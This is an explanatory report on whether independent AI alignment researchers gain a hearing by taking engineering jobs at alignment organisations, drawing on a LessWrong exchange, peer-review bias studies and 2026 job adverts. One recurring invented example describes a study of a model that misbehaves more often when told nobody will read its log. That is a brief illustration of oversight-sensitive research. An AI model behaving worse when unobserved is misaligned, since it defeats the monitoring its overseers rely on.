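# Should an unaffiliated AI safety researcher join an alignment organisation as an engineer?

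## What is being proposed, and what is the objection?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, including future systems far more capable than their makers. Alignment researchers usually work at an AI company, a nonprofit, a university or a government institute. Unaffiliated researchers instead live on grants, savings or wages from a job in another field. Many have their own research agenda, meaning a connected set of questions they plan to pursue for years and a view of how to answer them. People often advise them to take an engineering job, paid or unpaid, at an alignment organisation and to move from there into its discussions about research. The common objection is that the job would stop them working on the agenda they entered the field to pursue.

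### The exchange of May 2024

Both positions appear in the comments on *Fund me please* (2024), a post by Johannes C. Mayer on LessWrong, a web forum where alignment researchers discuss their work. On his profile at a sister forum, Mayer describes himself as an independent researcher in Germany and says he wants to understand how intelligence works so that he can build a system capable of a "narrow pivotal act". Researchers in the field use this term for one limited action, carried out with the help of AI, that would remove the danger from other AI systems.

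Mayer wanted the money for a collaborator. He had just led a project at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams do research together for some months, and had found that he got much more done with a partner than alone. About $90,000 a year would let the partner he had in mind work with him full-time. He could show a funder a research log, photographs of whiteboards and some large digital boards of notes, but he had no polished results, and he knew that this was a problem. He had also spent three years making video games, and he noted that anyone can see from a clip that a game works, while a reader has to understand the mathematics to judge whether a formalism makes sense. Several people had told him that grantmakers dislike projects of the "figure out intelligence" sort. He guessed that they think the problem is too hard and want proof that an applicant can make any progress on it.

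One commenter argued that Mayer, as a game developer, must be a good programmer, and so could surely work for free as an engineer at an alignment organisation "and then shift into discussions" with the people there.

Another commenter replied that this misunderstood Mayer's purpose. He was "aiming to actually solve the problem", not to contribute to alignment research. An engineering job would take him off his project, and he would be "approximately 0%" as useful in it.

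"So am I," a third commenter answered, adding that the same was true of a lot of would-be researchers. Many people think they have a shot at solving the problem, and "most are probably wrong". But this commenter did not defend the engineering job. An organisation would help only if its staff were willing to take in and support Mayer's ideas, and the commenter, who also had a private agenda, was not sure that either of them could find one. Someone else doubted that unpaid posts existed, since a volunteer still takes up staff time.

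Nobody in the exchange named an engineer who had moved into research discussions, or one who had taken the job and lost their research agenda as a result. Everyone argued from their assumptions about how organisations work.

### Leads, contributors and engineers

In this report, an alignment organisation is a company safety team, a nonprofit or a public institute whose staff do alignment research. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have such teams. Redwood Research and METR are nonprofits. Redwood studies how to keep unsafe AI systems from causing harm, and METR tests models for dangerous abilities. The idea of joining as an engineer and working one's way into the discussion fits university research groups less well, because a professor usually leads them and a professor needs a doctorate.

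The work ranges from empirical to theoretical. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes empirical work as experiments on current models, such as designing and running a test of whether a system is safe. Theoretical work means reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. A theorist might define a property that a safe algorithm should have, then try to prove that some algorithm has it. Programming is central to empirical work and often marginal to theoretical work. This matters for Mayer, whose whiteboards dealt with abstraction, planning and the structure of world models. 80,000 Hours notes that theoretical research has fewer jobs, especially for people who would carry out someone else's project, and that most of its jobs are probably in universities.

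The field's career advice has distinguished between people who choose projects and people who carry them out since at least 2021. In *FAQ*, a page of answers for people who wanted to become alignment researchers, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah (2021) described two roles. A research lead produces the agendas and themes. A "research helper", now more often called a research contributor, carries out projects that a lead has proposed, and needs less experience or education to start. Shah associated the lead's role with research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing and how to scope them, and the contributor's with research skill. He wrote that leads typically had a PhD in AI or something close to it, though he knew of several who did not.

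A research engineer mainly builds and runs experiments and the software they need. Most research engineers are contributors, a term that describes who chose the question rather than what the person does all day. Suppose a team wants to know whether a model behaves worse when it has reason to think that nobody is watching. The lead has decided that the question deserves half a year of work and has chosen what result would settle it. An engineer on the project writes the program that puts the model through ten thousand conversations, finds out why a tenth of them crashed, and plots the results from the rest. The engineer makes many decisions in that work, some of them hard, but usually doesn't decide whether to study the behaviour of unwatched models at all.

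### What has to be true for the advice to work

The commenter who recommended the engineering job put it in one sentence, but four claims are folded into it:

1. A good programmer with no post in the field can get the job.
2. Doing the job well earns credibility, meaning that others in the field become ready to spend time on the person's ideas before checking them.
3. Credibility brings a voice in the organisation's discussions about research.
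4. That voice helps the researcher's own agenda.

These claims form a chain, so the plan fails if any one of them is false, and the time lost depends on which one. A researcher who cannot get hired loses some months to applications, while one who gets hired, earns everybody's trust, joins the discussions and then discovers that no colleague cares about the agenda has lost years.

80,000 Hours says that strong software engineers could apply for empirical contributor roles "right now", even without a background in machine learning. It also says that these roles can be very hard to get, partly because there is a shortage of managers. If that is right, an able candidate can be turned down because the organisation has nobody free to supervise them.

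The argument for the second claim is that colleagues see things an outsider cannot show. A commenter on *Fund me please* put this well while doubting the rest of the plan. They argued that an organisation can look closely at a person's competence and trustworthiness and keep supervising them afterwards, while a grantmaker lacks the resources to do either. The weakness is that credibility in one subject does not fully carry over to another. Colleagues who watch someone repair a broken training run learn that this person is careful and honest about mistakes, but they learn little about whether the person's theory of intelligence is any good. In Shah's terms, they have seen the person's skill, but to support a private agenda they would have to believe in the person's taste. Some of the goodwill surely carries over, since people listen longer to a colleague they respect, but how much is an open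 question.

"Shift into discussions" is also ambiguous. It could mean attending the meetings where people talk about next year's projects, or having a say in which projects go ahead. Shah thought that a contributor could become a lead in some circumstances, but that this was relatively uncommon. He also counted independent research among the ways to acquire a lead's skills without a doctorate, which weakens any argument that cites him in favour of the job. His page dates from January 2021, when there were far fewer alignment jobs, so it is better evidence of where the terms come from than of the chances of becoming a lead today.

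As for the last claim, a voice in the organisation might help a researcher's agenda by persuading the organisation to adopt it. More modestly, a colleague might join in, or might spot a flaw in conversation and save the researcher two years of work. Mayer was asking for one collaborator, and an office full of alignment researchers is a reasonable place to look for one.

Mayer would also earn a salary, even if he had no say in the organisation. 80,000 Hours reports that the median software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area earned $222,000 in 2020, and that even nonprofits in the field offer competitive wages. The $90,000 Mayer wanted for his partner is about two fifths of that, before tax. The partner would then spend most of the week working without him, which defeats the purpose of having a partner, but a few years of saving could pay for a period in which both were free. The commenter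 actually proposed an unpaid job, which would not have this benefit.

### What has to be true for the objection to work

The reply about "approximately 0%" contains three claims:

1. The researcher's own agenda stops.
2. The engineering is worth little.
3. The agenda is worth a lot.

None of them contradicts the advice. A job can get people to listen to a researcher's ideas and also stop the researcher's own work. The decision then depends on how long that work would stop and how much being listened to is worth.

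Displacement is the loss of work on one's own agenda when time and attention go to an employer's. The commenter who defended Mayer thought it would be total, but its extent depends on the agenda as well as the job. For Mayer it would be nearly total, because he wanted to build an AI that people understand, and most empirical teams run experiments on neural networks that nobody fully understands. The same job might displace much less for a researcher whose agenda is a variation on something the employer already studies, and might even supply the computing power and data that the agenda needs.

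As well as time, an engineer on someone else's project loses the freedom to change direction during working hours. An admirer of Mayer's in the same comments, who had met him six times, urged funders to back the person instead of the project, so that he could say "oops" and change direction as soon as he hit an obstacle he could not get past. Losing this freedom matters most for a researcher whose agenda is still changing, as most young agendas are.

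Other people have claimed that engineering in general is worth little. In *all agi safety questions welcome especially basic ones*, a thread for newcomers on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter was puzzled that career guides recommend software engineering so warmly. The commenter argued that talented engineers are plentiful, while few people can find research directions that might reduce the risk of catastrophe and then lead the projects. The same commenter offered a reply, which was that some of the knowledge involved is dangerous to spread, so an organisation cannot hire just anyone. 80,000 Hours sees a strong need for engineers as well as researchers. Both views can be right, because an individual engineer adds only the difference between their work and what the runner-up for the job would have done. That difference can be small even when engineering is indispensable to the project.

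The third claim matters most, and it depends on how two probabilities compare. Let V be the value of solving the alignment problem, p the chance that the researcher's own agenda solves it, and q the amount by which the researcher's engineering raises the chance that the organisation's agenda does. Working alone is then worth pV and the job is worth qV, so the job is q/p times as useful. The enormous stakes make solving the problem sound much grander than contributing to it, but they don't affect the comparison because V multiplies both sides.

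What is left is a contest between two small numbers. Say, with invented figures, that Mayer's agenda has one chance in ten thousand. If his engineering would raise an organisation's chances by one in a million, the job is 1% as useful as his own work, and "approximately 0%" is fair. If it would raise them by one in twenty thousand, the job is half as useful, and the phrase is badly wrong. (Counting only complete solutions probably flatters the lone theorist a little, since a test that catches one dangerous behaviour is worth something even if the problem as a whole stays open.)

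Mayer's admirer did not think p was large. This person wrote that the project was very unlikely to work, but so was every other project, and this one seemed better than almost all of them. Another commenter went further, saying that no existing alignment research was promising. Anyone who believes that should put q close to zero for every engineer at every organisation, and should advise them all to leave. That position is coherent, but the "0%" depends on a judgement of the organisations' research, so a reader who thinks that research has decent prospects cannot consistently accept the figure.

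The third commenter says that most of the people who think they can solve the problem are probably wrong. If a hundred researchers each feel sure of their own agenda and at most a couple of the agendas are any good, then feeling sure is weak evidence, and each researcher should lower p. That does not show the job is better, because the same point applies to research leads inside organisations. 80,000 Hours tells readers that people in the field strongly disagree about what will work, that somebody will think whatever they choose is useless, and that they should probably be uncertain about their own agenda as well. A cool reception is therefore weak evidence too. To estimate p better, an unaffiliated researcher needs other people to examine the work closely enough to find what is wrong with it, which is hard to arrange from outside an organisation.

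## Why do unaffiliated researchers struggle to get a hearing?

Few people will examine a stranger's agenda closely, because it takes hours and usually yields nothing useful. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hundred strangers each send an alignment researcher an agenda, that two of the agendas are good, and that judging each one takes five hours. Reading them all would take 500 hours, a quarter of a working year, or 250 hours per good agenda. If the researcher reads only the ten whose authors a colleague has recommended, and one of those is good, the researcher spends 50 hours per good agenda, so any busy person will rely on recommendations. The other good agenda goes unread, and its author can't tell whether experts rejected it or never looked at it.

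Reading takes time, so even diligent, fair-minded readers first look for a sign of quality they can check in seconds, such as an employer's name, a doctorate or a friend's recommendation.

People who work outside the big institutions also favour people they already know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, had to vet applicants for his new team, Dovetail. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, he says that a random applicant makes him think "Well, now I have to vet you", while someone he already knows is "just so much easier". Hiring managers in the field also prefer people they have worked with. A LessWrong post, *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), advises grantmakers to work out which projects should exist and make them happen, instead of waiting for applications. It adds that most great ideas come from the grantmaker's own network. That may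 be good advice, but it puts researchers outside those networks at a disadvantage.

The comments on *Fund me please* show how little even a sympathetic audience may read. One commenter, who did the same kind of conceptual research as Mayer, said that knowing more theoretical computer science saves a researcher from rebuilding the mathematical scaffolding. Mayer asked what he was rebuilding, and what the commenter had seen that suggested it. The commenter replied that the remark was general and that they had not looked very deeply into his work, which was on their to-do list.

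Much of the discussion was about an anecdote that anyone could have an opinion on. Mayer had broken a glass during a work session, left most of the splinters on the floor to keep his train of thought, and later stepped on one. A commenter advised him to write in a way that made people cringe less, but granted that little about the post was objectively bad.

Mayer's admirer did take the time to evaluate his work, going through a decent share of his posts and videos, on top of their meetings, before endorsing his approach. But the admirer conceded that the endorsement would carry little weight with people who did not know them. The evaluation was of almost no use to anyone else because the admirer had no credibility either.

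### Why theory suffers most

Mayer contrasts video games, which anyone can judge, with mathematics, which only a specialist can judge. This difference explains why some researchers have a much harder time getting a hearing than others. He could imagine a research result as convincing as a game clip, such as a video of an algorithm that uses no neural networks, learns Minecraft from scratch in a couple of days, and then finds a diamond in under an hour. A viewer would need little technical knowledge to see that this mattered.

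Most research on current models falls well short of that but still yields things a stranger can check, such as a graph or runnable code. A theorist may have only definitions to show for the first two years, and it is hard to tell how useful a definition is until someone has built on it. Mayer hoped his whiteboards would at least look like the work of someone heading in the right direction, but he was highly uncertain whether he could judge someone else's. A grantmaker with a pile of applications is in a worse position to judge.

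Also, few people are qualified to judge this kind of research. The commenter with the to-do list thought academic mentors were very unlikely to teach the skills it requires, even in theoretical computer science. The commenter had begun to understand it only after being mentored by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where much of the early thinking about alignment took place.

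Authors are responsible for some of the time it takes to understand their work. Mayer had a description of his project but didn't link to it in the post because he thought it was too unfocused, and his admirer didn't know of a good summary. An unaffiliated researcher doesn't need anyone's permission to write two clear pages explaining the theory and what would show it to be wrong, which might cut the five hours to one.

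### Does the name change the verdict?

Scientists have tested this experimentally in peer review, where a journal or conference asks experts to judge a paper before accepting it. The experts can see who wrote the paper in single-blind review but not in double-blind review.

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, report an experiment at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. They split the reviewers at random into two groups and gave almost all of 500 papers to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. They used the blinded reviewers' scores to measure each paper's quality. At equal measured quality, the odds of a positive score from a reviewer who saw the names were 1.63 times as high if the paper had a famous author, 1.58 times as high if it came from a top university, and 2.10 times as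 high if an author worked at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. A paper with a 20% chance of a positive score would rise to about 29%, 28% or 34%, respectively.

Names also affected which papers reviewers chose. Reviewers at this conference first bid for the papers they would like to review. Those who saw names bid for 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for those who did not, and their bids slightly favoured papers from top universities and companies.

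These multipliers are less reliable than they look. In *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, Ivan Stelmakh, Nihar Shah and Aarti Singh (2019) pointed out that blinded reviewers agreed with each other only weakly, so their scores are an imprecise measure of quality. If papers from Google really are better on average, the scores miss part of the difference, and that part shows up in the statistical test as an effect of the name. In simulations with no bias, the test could still report bias half the time or more. This criticism does not disprove the bias, but it applies most strongly to top universities and companies, where a real difference in quality is most plausible.

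Showing everyone the same paper gets round the problem. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) did this with a finance paper by Vernon L. Smith, a Nobel laureate with some 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university who had 42. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review it, and each invitation named Smith, Inoua or no author. Reviewers who accepted an invitation without a name then received a manuscript that named Smith, Inoua or no author.

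| Author shown | Accepted the invitation (of those who replied) | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 28.5% | 65% | 10% |
| Nobody | 30.7% | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 38.5% | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the same information as newer and the same conclusions as better supported. Their reports were anonymous, so they had nothing to gain by flattering him. They most likely knew his earlier work and assumed that this paper was good too.

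The rejection figures make Inoua's disadvantage look clearer than it was. An unknown name did no measurable harm at the invitation stage, as the gap between 28.5% and 30.7% could easily be chance. Reviewers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they accepted the invitation judged it less harshly than those who found out later. Once Huber and colleagues allowed for this, Inoua's disadvantage against an anonymous paper was no longer statistically significant. People who choose to read an unknown author seem to be friendlier than average. Mayer's readers were also volunteers, so his trouble may have come less from harsh judgements than from having so few readers.

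This is one paper in one field, but other work has mostly found similar results. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examined 5,027 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that began hiding authors' names in 2018, and found that the most prestigious authors' scores fell after the change. An older experiment, described by Tomkins and colleagues, is a partial exception. The economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers to single-blind or double-blind review and found that authors outside academia did better when reviewers could see who they were. Many of them may have worked for central banks and similar institutions, which have prestige of their own.

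None of these experiments involved alignment research, and it would be unwise to apply their numbers to it, for two reasons. Conferences and journals assign reviewers, so every paper in the experiments was read, but nobody has to read a forum post. The reviewers also judged finished papers, whereas a grantmaker reading a research agenda has to predict what a person will do over the next two years, and a good record is evidence about that. So names probably matter more in alignment than in these experiments, and part of their influence is justified.

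The figure for company affiliation is the most relevant to someone considering the engineering job, because an engineer at Google DeepMind has the company's name beside their own from the first day, before any colleague has judged their ideas.

### Starting with nothing

By 1968, the sociologist Robert K. Merton had named this pattern the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have. As he restated it in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), eminent scientists get too much credit for their contributions, and unknown ones get too little for comparable work. His evidence came largely from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who benefited from the effect and so had no personal reason to complain about it.

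S. K. Roy, a student of the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, ran important experiments on improving strains of rice. Haldane thought Roy deserved about 95% of the credit but did not expect him to get it, because Roy had no doctorate. Haldane predicted that others would reason, "So either the research is no good, or I did it."

Merton also quotes a case relevant to engineers who publish with a famous research lead. The biologists R. C. Lewontin and J. L. Hubby wrote two papers together and published them back to back, with each man as first author of one. Lewontin was already well known to readers, and his paper received about 525 citations while Hubby's received about 310, although both men regarded the work as fully shared. (Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's applied it, which may explain some of the gap.) An engineer in Hubby's position may become highly credible to colleagues who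 saw who did what but remain almost unknown to everyone else.

Advantages of this kind build on one another. Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, who had observed a life sciences laboratory, described the process in 1979 as a cycle of credit. Hessels, Franssen and colleagues (2019) set out its six stages in *Variation in Valuation*. Money pays for staff and equipment, which produce data. Scientists turn the data into arguments and the arguments into publications. Publications bring recognition, which brings more money. Latour and Woolgar used "credibility" to mean whatever allows scientists to keep doing science, which is broader than colleagues' willingness to listen.

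Someone who starts with nothing can't get the cycle started. Mayer had almost no money, so he could not pay his partner. Without a partner he worked slowly and had nothing polished to publish, and without publications he had little recognition and no grant. He found that he was extremely slow even at writing the grant application alone. He estimated that working with a collaborator made him 15 to 50 times as productive as normal, which is hard to believe, but missing out on even a doubling would be enough to keep him stuck. One commenter sensibly asked why he didn't find someone to write the application with him, since an application takes only weeks and getting help with it is one of the easier ways to start the cycle.

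To get started, an unaffiliated researcher needs a source of support, such as savings, a grant from an unusually bold funder, or a job. An employer provides money, equipment and colleagues together, which is the best argument for the engineering route. However, the resulting data, arguments and publications concern the employer's questions, so the researcher becomes known for work on those questions.

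Even established researchers may be at a disadvantage at conferences in their own subject where they have rarely published. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* (Seeber and Bacchelli, 2017) examined 21,535 papers from 71 large computer science conferences. Teams whose most published member had more than 85 publications overall, but no more than two at the conference, wrote 11% of the papers at conferences that hid authors' names and 6% at those that showed them. Seeber and Bacchelli had no data on rejected papers, so experienced newcomers could simply submit less often where names are visible. The results may also be little guide to how true beginners fare. The study found no disadvantage for newcomers to computer science as a whole, but it counted a team as new if its most prolific member had up to 41 publications.

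### Ideas that are unsafe to publish

Some alignment researchers also think they should keep some of their ideas secret. A theory of intelligence good enough to make AI systems safe might also help someone build more powerful ones. Mayer wrote in *Fund me please* that if he had the Minecraft algorithm, he would not want the public to know about it, and that he was unsure at what point a result became too dangerous to publish. He could therefore show less of his evidence as it got better.

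A funder can't just take such a person's word, because anyone can say that their best work is too dangerous to reveal, including people who have no good work. If the claim is true, the commenter with a private agenda pointed out, the research might advance AI capabilities, and a grantmaker has no way to know that the researcher will resist the temptation to profit from a breakthrough, or keep it from leaking. The same commenter added that a secret agenda is a riskier bet because it has to be valuable on its own, while published ideas can help the field piece by piece even if the full agenda fails.

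A job removes the lack of trust more directly than it removes any other obstacle to a hearing. An employer can vet and supervise its staff in ways a grantmaker cannot, and once it has vetted someone, it can move them between projects. A researcher inside an organisation can also show a sensitive result to a few colleagues who are bound by the same rules.

An AI company has more to gain from a capabilities idea than almost anyone, so a researcher who joins one to discuss such an idea safely may be giving it to the people most able to use it. A nonprofit that doesn't build frontier models is a safer place to discuss the idea, though its staff would still have to keep it secret.

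### The case for filters

An academic philosopher wanted AI researchers to take outside warnings seriously, believing that they were making critical mistakes that someone with a different background could see. According to the philosopher's LessWrong post, *Why don't most AI researcher engage with Less Wrong?*, good arguments alone had often failed to make the researchers listen, because they saw "an outsider and newbie, not to be trusted".

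The philosopher nevertheless defended demands for publications, precise mathematics and working code as a form of quality control, since academics "literally cannot afford to read every blog they come across". Researchers who knew the site had told the philosopher that they could not see how the approach of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, would work mathematically or in code, and that it was not yet rigorous enough even to disprove. The philosopher also admitted not knowing a great deal of what AI researchers know. The post compares the situation to petitioning aristocrats who sneer at one's clothes and curtsey. Such treatment is unjust, but a petitioner who learns court manners will probably also learn why the proposal was impractical.

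The philosopher had asked why people don't listen. One reader replied that paragraphs should stay under 1,200 characters and apologised for being unable to read the text because its paragraphs were too long.

Many outsiders have not learned the existing work, and a reader who has seen known ideas reinvented many times will expect it to happen again. Alignment researchers face the same complaint from academics. Transformer reports that specialists in natural language processing are frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. The specialists say these newcomers ignore mainstream academic venues and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" known methods. Alignment researchers who have faced this complaint know that screening out outsiders can be reasonable and still miss good work, such as a solution to a problem that insiders could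 not solve.

When an unaffiliated researcher gets no answer, the most likely reason is that nobody has read the work. Researchers in this position sometimes suspect that experts punish them for originality, but the evidence for that is weak. *Is novel research worth doing?*, an analysis of peer review at 49 journals, found no strong link between a paper's novelty and what reviewers recommended.

### A small field that publishes its own work

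Alignment researchers have largely built their own system for training people, funding them and publishing results. Many post their findings first on LessWrong or on preprint servers, where papers appear before review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, gave speed as one reason, telling Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time in this field. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, collected the explanations that researchers outside universities gave him in 2023 for not publishing in machine learning venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

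An unaffiliated researcher, like anyone else, can post on LessWrong the same afternoon, but no editor will find readers for the post. A conference is slower, but it has to assign reviewers, and at ICLR those reviewers don't see the author's name. The reviews may not be very good. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment on 530 conference submissions, found that single-blind and double-blind reviewers had only 40% of their top-rated papers in common, partly because of noise in the reviewing. Overworked academics have also begun to use ChatGPT to write their reviews. A theorist with a long, unfinished agenda can seldom get even a poor review, because conferences judge finished papers.

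The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits members only once existing members have "significant trust" in them. Its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough, and suggest posting a lot of excellent alignment writing on LessWrong. An engineer at a famous company therefore has to earn membership the same way as Mayer, and has less free time to write.

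Competition for attention is also growing. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, grew about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. The number of experienced people who could read applicants' ideas has surely not grown as fast. Much of the field's money comes from a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The best known of these donors is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is also Transformer's main funder. When a few funders share friends and tastes, a refusal from one makes a refusal from the next more likely.

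Most of these people live in or near San Francisco or London, where they share offices and houses and are sometimes in relationships with each other. They can ask a colleague about an idea over lunch. Mayer noticed that people thought much more highly of him once they had met him one-to-one, so he offered a video call to anyone even vaguely considering funding him.

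## Do engineers in alignment organisations take part in deciding the research?

Mayer's adviser assumed that an engineer at an alignment organisation can move into its research discussions. Andy Jones (2021) made the best-known argument for this assumption in a recruitment post, *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*. He wrote that Anthropic, where he worked, had no hard distinction between researchers and engineers, and that the boundary was dissolving at every industrial lab he knew.

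Jones's reasoning began with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Until then, people who worried about advanced AI could do little more than predict what would go wrong. GPT-3 was limited, but it plausibly had some of the faults that later systems would have, so researchers could start running experiments. Those experiments needed custom software. Jones put the projects at hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had learned to manage anything that big.

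Jones contrasted this with an older kind of organisation, in which researchers come up with a prototype and hand it to engineers to clean up. Engineers there see an experiment only after someone else has decided what it measures. Jones argued that with large models even the prototype takes serious engineering, so engineers have to be there from the start. Although he didn't say so, whoever builds the first version of an experiment also makes dozens of small choices about what it measures, and those choices are part of the research.

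He expected readers to find this hard to believe, so he gave four anecdotes. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. Some of the purest engineers at Anthropic spent weeks studying learning curves, which show how a model improves during training, and trying variants of the model's design. One of the purest researchers had spent a week rewriting the protocol that lets programs on different machines call each other. The new hire his colleagues had been most excited about was an engineer who built computing clusters as a hobby.

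Only some of this evidence supports Mayer's adviser. The researcher who rewrote a protocol had moved from research into engineering, rather than the other way round, and a team can be delighted to have someone build its cluster without asking that person what to study. The engineers who tried out new designs were certainly doing research, but someone else may have picked the question.

Jones thought the older view did damage because good engineers who believed it applied for research posts, where interviewers judged them on their weaker skills. One reader commented that they would accept this as the explanation for the rejection they had just received for a researcher position at Anthropic.

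### How employers describe the jobs in 2026

Anthropic was in its first year when Jones wrote, and small organisations often blur their job titles. It has since grown enormously and still makes the same case. *Shape how AI meets the world*, its careers page in November 2026, says that engineers do lots of research, that researchers do lots of engineering, and that an engineer will have "as much input into Anthropic's direction as anyone else". The last claim can't be literally true, because the company has a chief executive, but it is believable if it means that nobody discounts an idea because an engineer had it.

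In July 2025 Anthropic also told applicants, in *Join the team making AI safe*, that research and engineering hires all shared one title, Member of Technical Staff. The 2026 page leaves out the shared title, perhaps because the policy changed, or perhaps just because the page is shorter. Even if the two jobs have merged, people still come to them from one background or the other. The older page described candidates' experience as "strongly bimodal", so Anthropic had designed its interviews to suit either background.

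Organisations also differ in how far they have merged the engineer and scientist roles. In April 2026, Anthropic's vacancy list, *Join our team*, had a combined "Research Engineer / Scientist" role on the alignment science team, but separate research engineer and research scientist roles on the interpretability team. OpenAI uses a single advertisement, *Researcher, Alignment*, for both. Redwood Research puts all such people in one category, "Technical Staff". At Google DeepMind, Farquhar and Shah (2026) write in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that they think of everyone they hire as a "member of technical staff", with some leaning more towards engineering and others towards science. Google's formal titles still distinguish the two, and Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026) offers posts as either a research scientist or a software engineer.

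An engineer's duties matter more here than their title. OpenAI wants someone who can start from a vague question about a model's behaviour, form a hypothesis, build and run the test, and decide what the evidence supports. Those duties cover nearly all of an experiment, though it is unclear who chooses the question.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has kept much more of the old division between scientists and engineers. In its 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, scientists propose and design the experiments, while engineers build the systems that make those experiments possible and fast. The institute asks scientists for good research taste and the ability to write a research proposal, and engineers for an understanding of what research scientists need. Both jobs are on the same pay scale, and the institute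 welcomes people who fall between the two, so engineers there do not rank below scientists. But they can get the job without showing research taste, and would have to demonstrate it to colleagues later.

At the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, an engineer's influence on the research depends on seniority. Its job advertisement *Research Engineer* lists designing and running experiments, building tools and turning results into publishable research. *Senior Research Engineer* (2026) lists the same duties and adds "full ownership of research projects, from premise to publication", with input from an adviser. For the senior job, the Center looks for a master's degree or doctorate, at least four years of research experience and several papers at top conferences. Few unaffiliated researchers have that record, and those who do have less need of the job.

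When FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, had twelve staff, it promised engineers authorship and expected everyone on a project to help shape its direction, according to its *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)*. It now has more than thirty staff, and its *Senior Research Engineer* describes a post for someone who joins an existing line of work and leads projects within it. Scientists are limited too, as *Research Scientist* describes them taking ownership of "existing AI alignment research agendas". FAR.AI does invite pitches for new directions, but it addresses that invitation to senior researchers with a strong vision. If Mayer joined as an engineer and then became a scientist, he would still be working on someone else's agenda.

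| Organisation | Who proposes experiments | Who is an author | One title for both jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Engineers and researchers | Engineers on every paper, often first | In alignment science, yes; in interpretability, no |
| OpenAI | Whoever holds the combined job | Not specified | One advertisement covers both |
| Google DeepMind | Scientists and engineers | Not specified | Informally yes, formally no |
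| AI Security Institute | Mainly scientists | Scientists; engineers not mentioned | No, but people can fall in between |
| FAR.AI | Scientists and engineers, within existing agendas | Scientists and engineers | Yes |
| Center for AI Safety | Engineers design them; senior engineers own whole projects | Engineers | No |
| Redwood Research | Technical staff | Technical staff | Yes |

Employers wrote all of these descriptions to attract applicants, so the descriptions are more reliable about duties than about influence. Authorship is the easiest part to check, because papers are public. But it is weak evidence of a say in the research, since running the experiments well is enough to be named as an author on most papers. The order of names is slightly better evidence. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it. In 2022, a research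 engineer was the last author of a paper from DeepMind's alignment researchers.

### From running an experiment to choosing a question

Job advertisements don't explain how a new engineer comes to influence the research. Take again the team testing whether a model behaves worse when given evidence that nobody is watching. The engineer begins by running the lead's design. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model misbehaves in 2% of conversations when the prompt states that staff will read the log, and in 4% when it states that nobody will. The lead is pleased, but the engineer, who has spent a week reading transcripts to find out why some conversations crashed, has noticed that the second prompt is three times as long as the first. If models behave worse after long prompts, length alone could explain the doubling.

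An engineer needs no authority to point this out or to propose the next test. That test is a third batch of conversations, using a prompt as long as the second that mentions the staff reading the log and then adds irrelevant text about office furniture. If the model misbehaves in 4% of those as well, the team has learned about the effect of long prompts, not the effect of being watched. If the figure is 2%, the original finding is much stronger. The batch takes an afternoon, so the lead can agree to it without having to trust the engineer much.

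Suppose the result is 2%, and the lead gives the engineer the follow-up project, which is to find out whether other models do the same. The engineer now chooses the models, decides what counts as misbehaviour, directs a colleague and writes most of the paper. A bad choice would waste three months of two people's time, so the lead wants some evidence of judgement first, which the engineer gave by noticing the problem with prompt length. Debugging a crash shows skill, but noticing that a result might mean something else, and finding a quick way to check, is closer to research taste, which is hard to see from outside.

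Then the engineer has a bigger idea, which is that the team should study how models work out whether anyone is watching, instead of what they do when unwatched. That would take four people off other work for half a year. Framing the research question is a lead's job, and being good at debugging won't be enough for the engineer to win the argument.

In *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* (2025), Shah wrote that people on his team generally choose their own work, as long as they can convince him that it has "a decent theory of change", meaning a believable account of how it would make AI safer, and can find enough collaborators. He guessed that his own views drove roughly half of the team's priorities, which he called "a completely made up number", partly through formal authority and partly because people agreed with him or deferred to him. If thirty other people (an arbitrary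 number) shared the remaining half equally, each would have less than 2% of the influence over priorities. A new engineer would probably have less than that at first, though an outsider has close to none.

His own taste therefore counts for a lot. He says openly that he prefers "roofshots", simple or obvious work that someone has to foresee and do well, to research breakthroughs. He also favours projects that Google will want to build into its systems, or that need a big company's models and computing power. An engineer who proposed the study of how models detect an audience would have a good chance with him. A proposal for a new theory of intelligence would probably have less chance, because it would require a breakthrough and wouldn't need Google's models or computing power.

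Google DeepMind promised in its 2025 and 2026 recruitment posts that any team member can raise an objection and "will be listened to". (Shah prefaced his praise of the team's culture in 2025 by conceding that everyone says this.) Having their objections heard gives engineers some say in the research, but much less than being able to start their own projects would.

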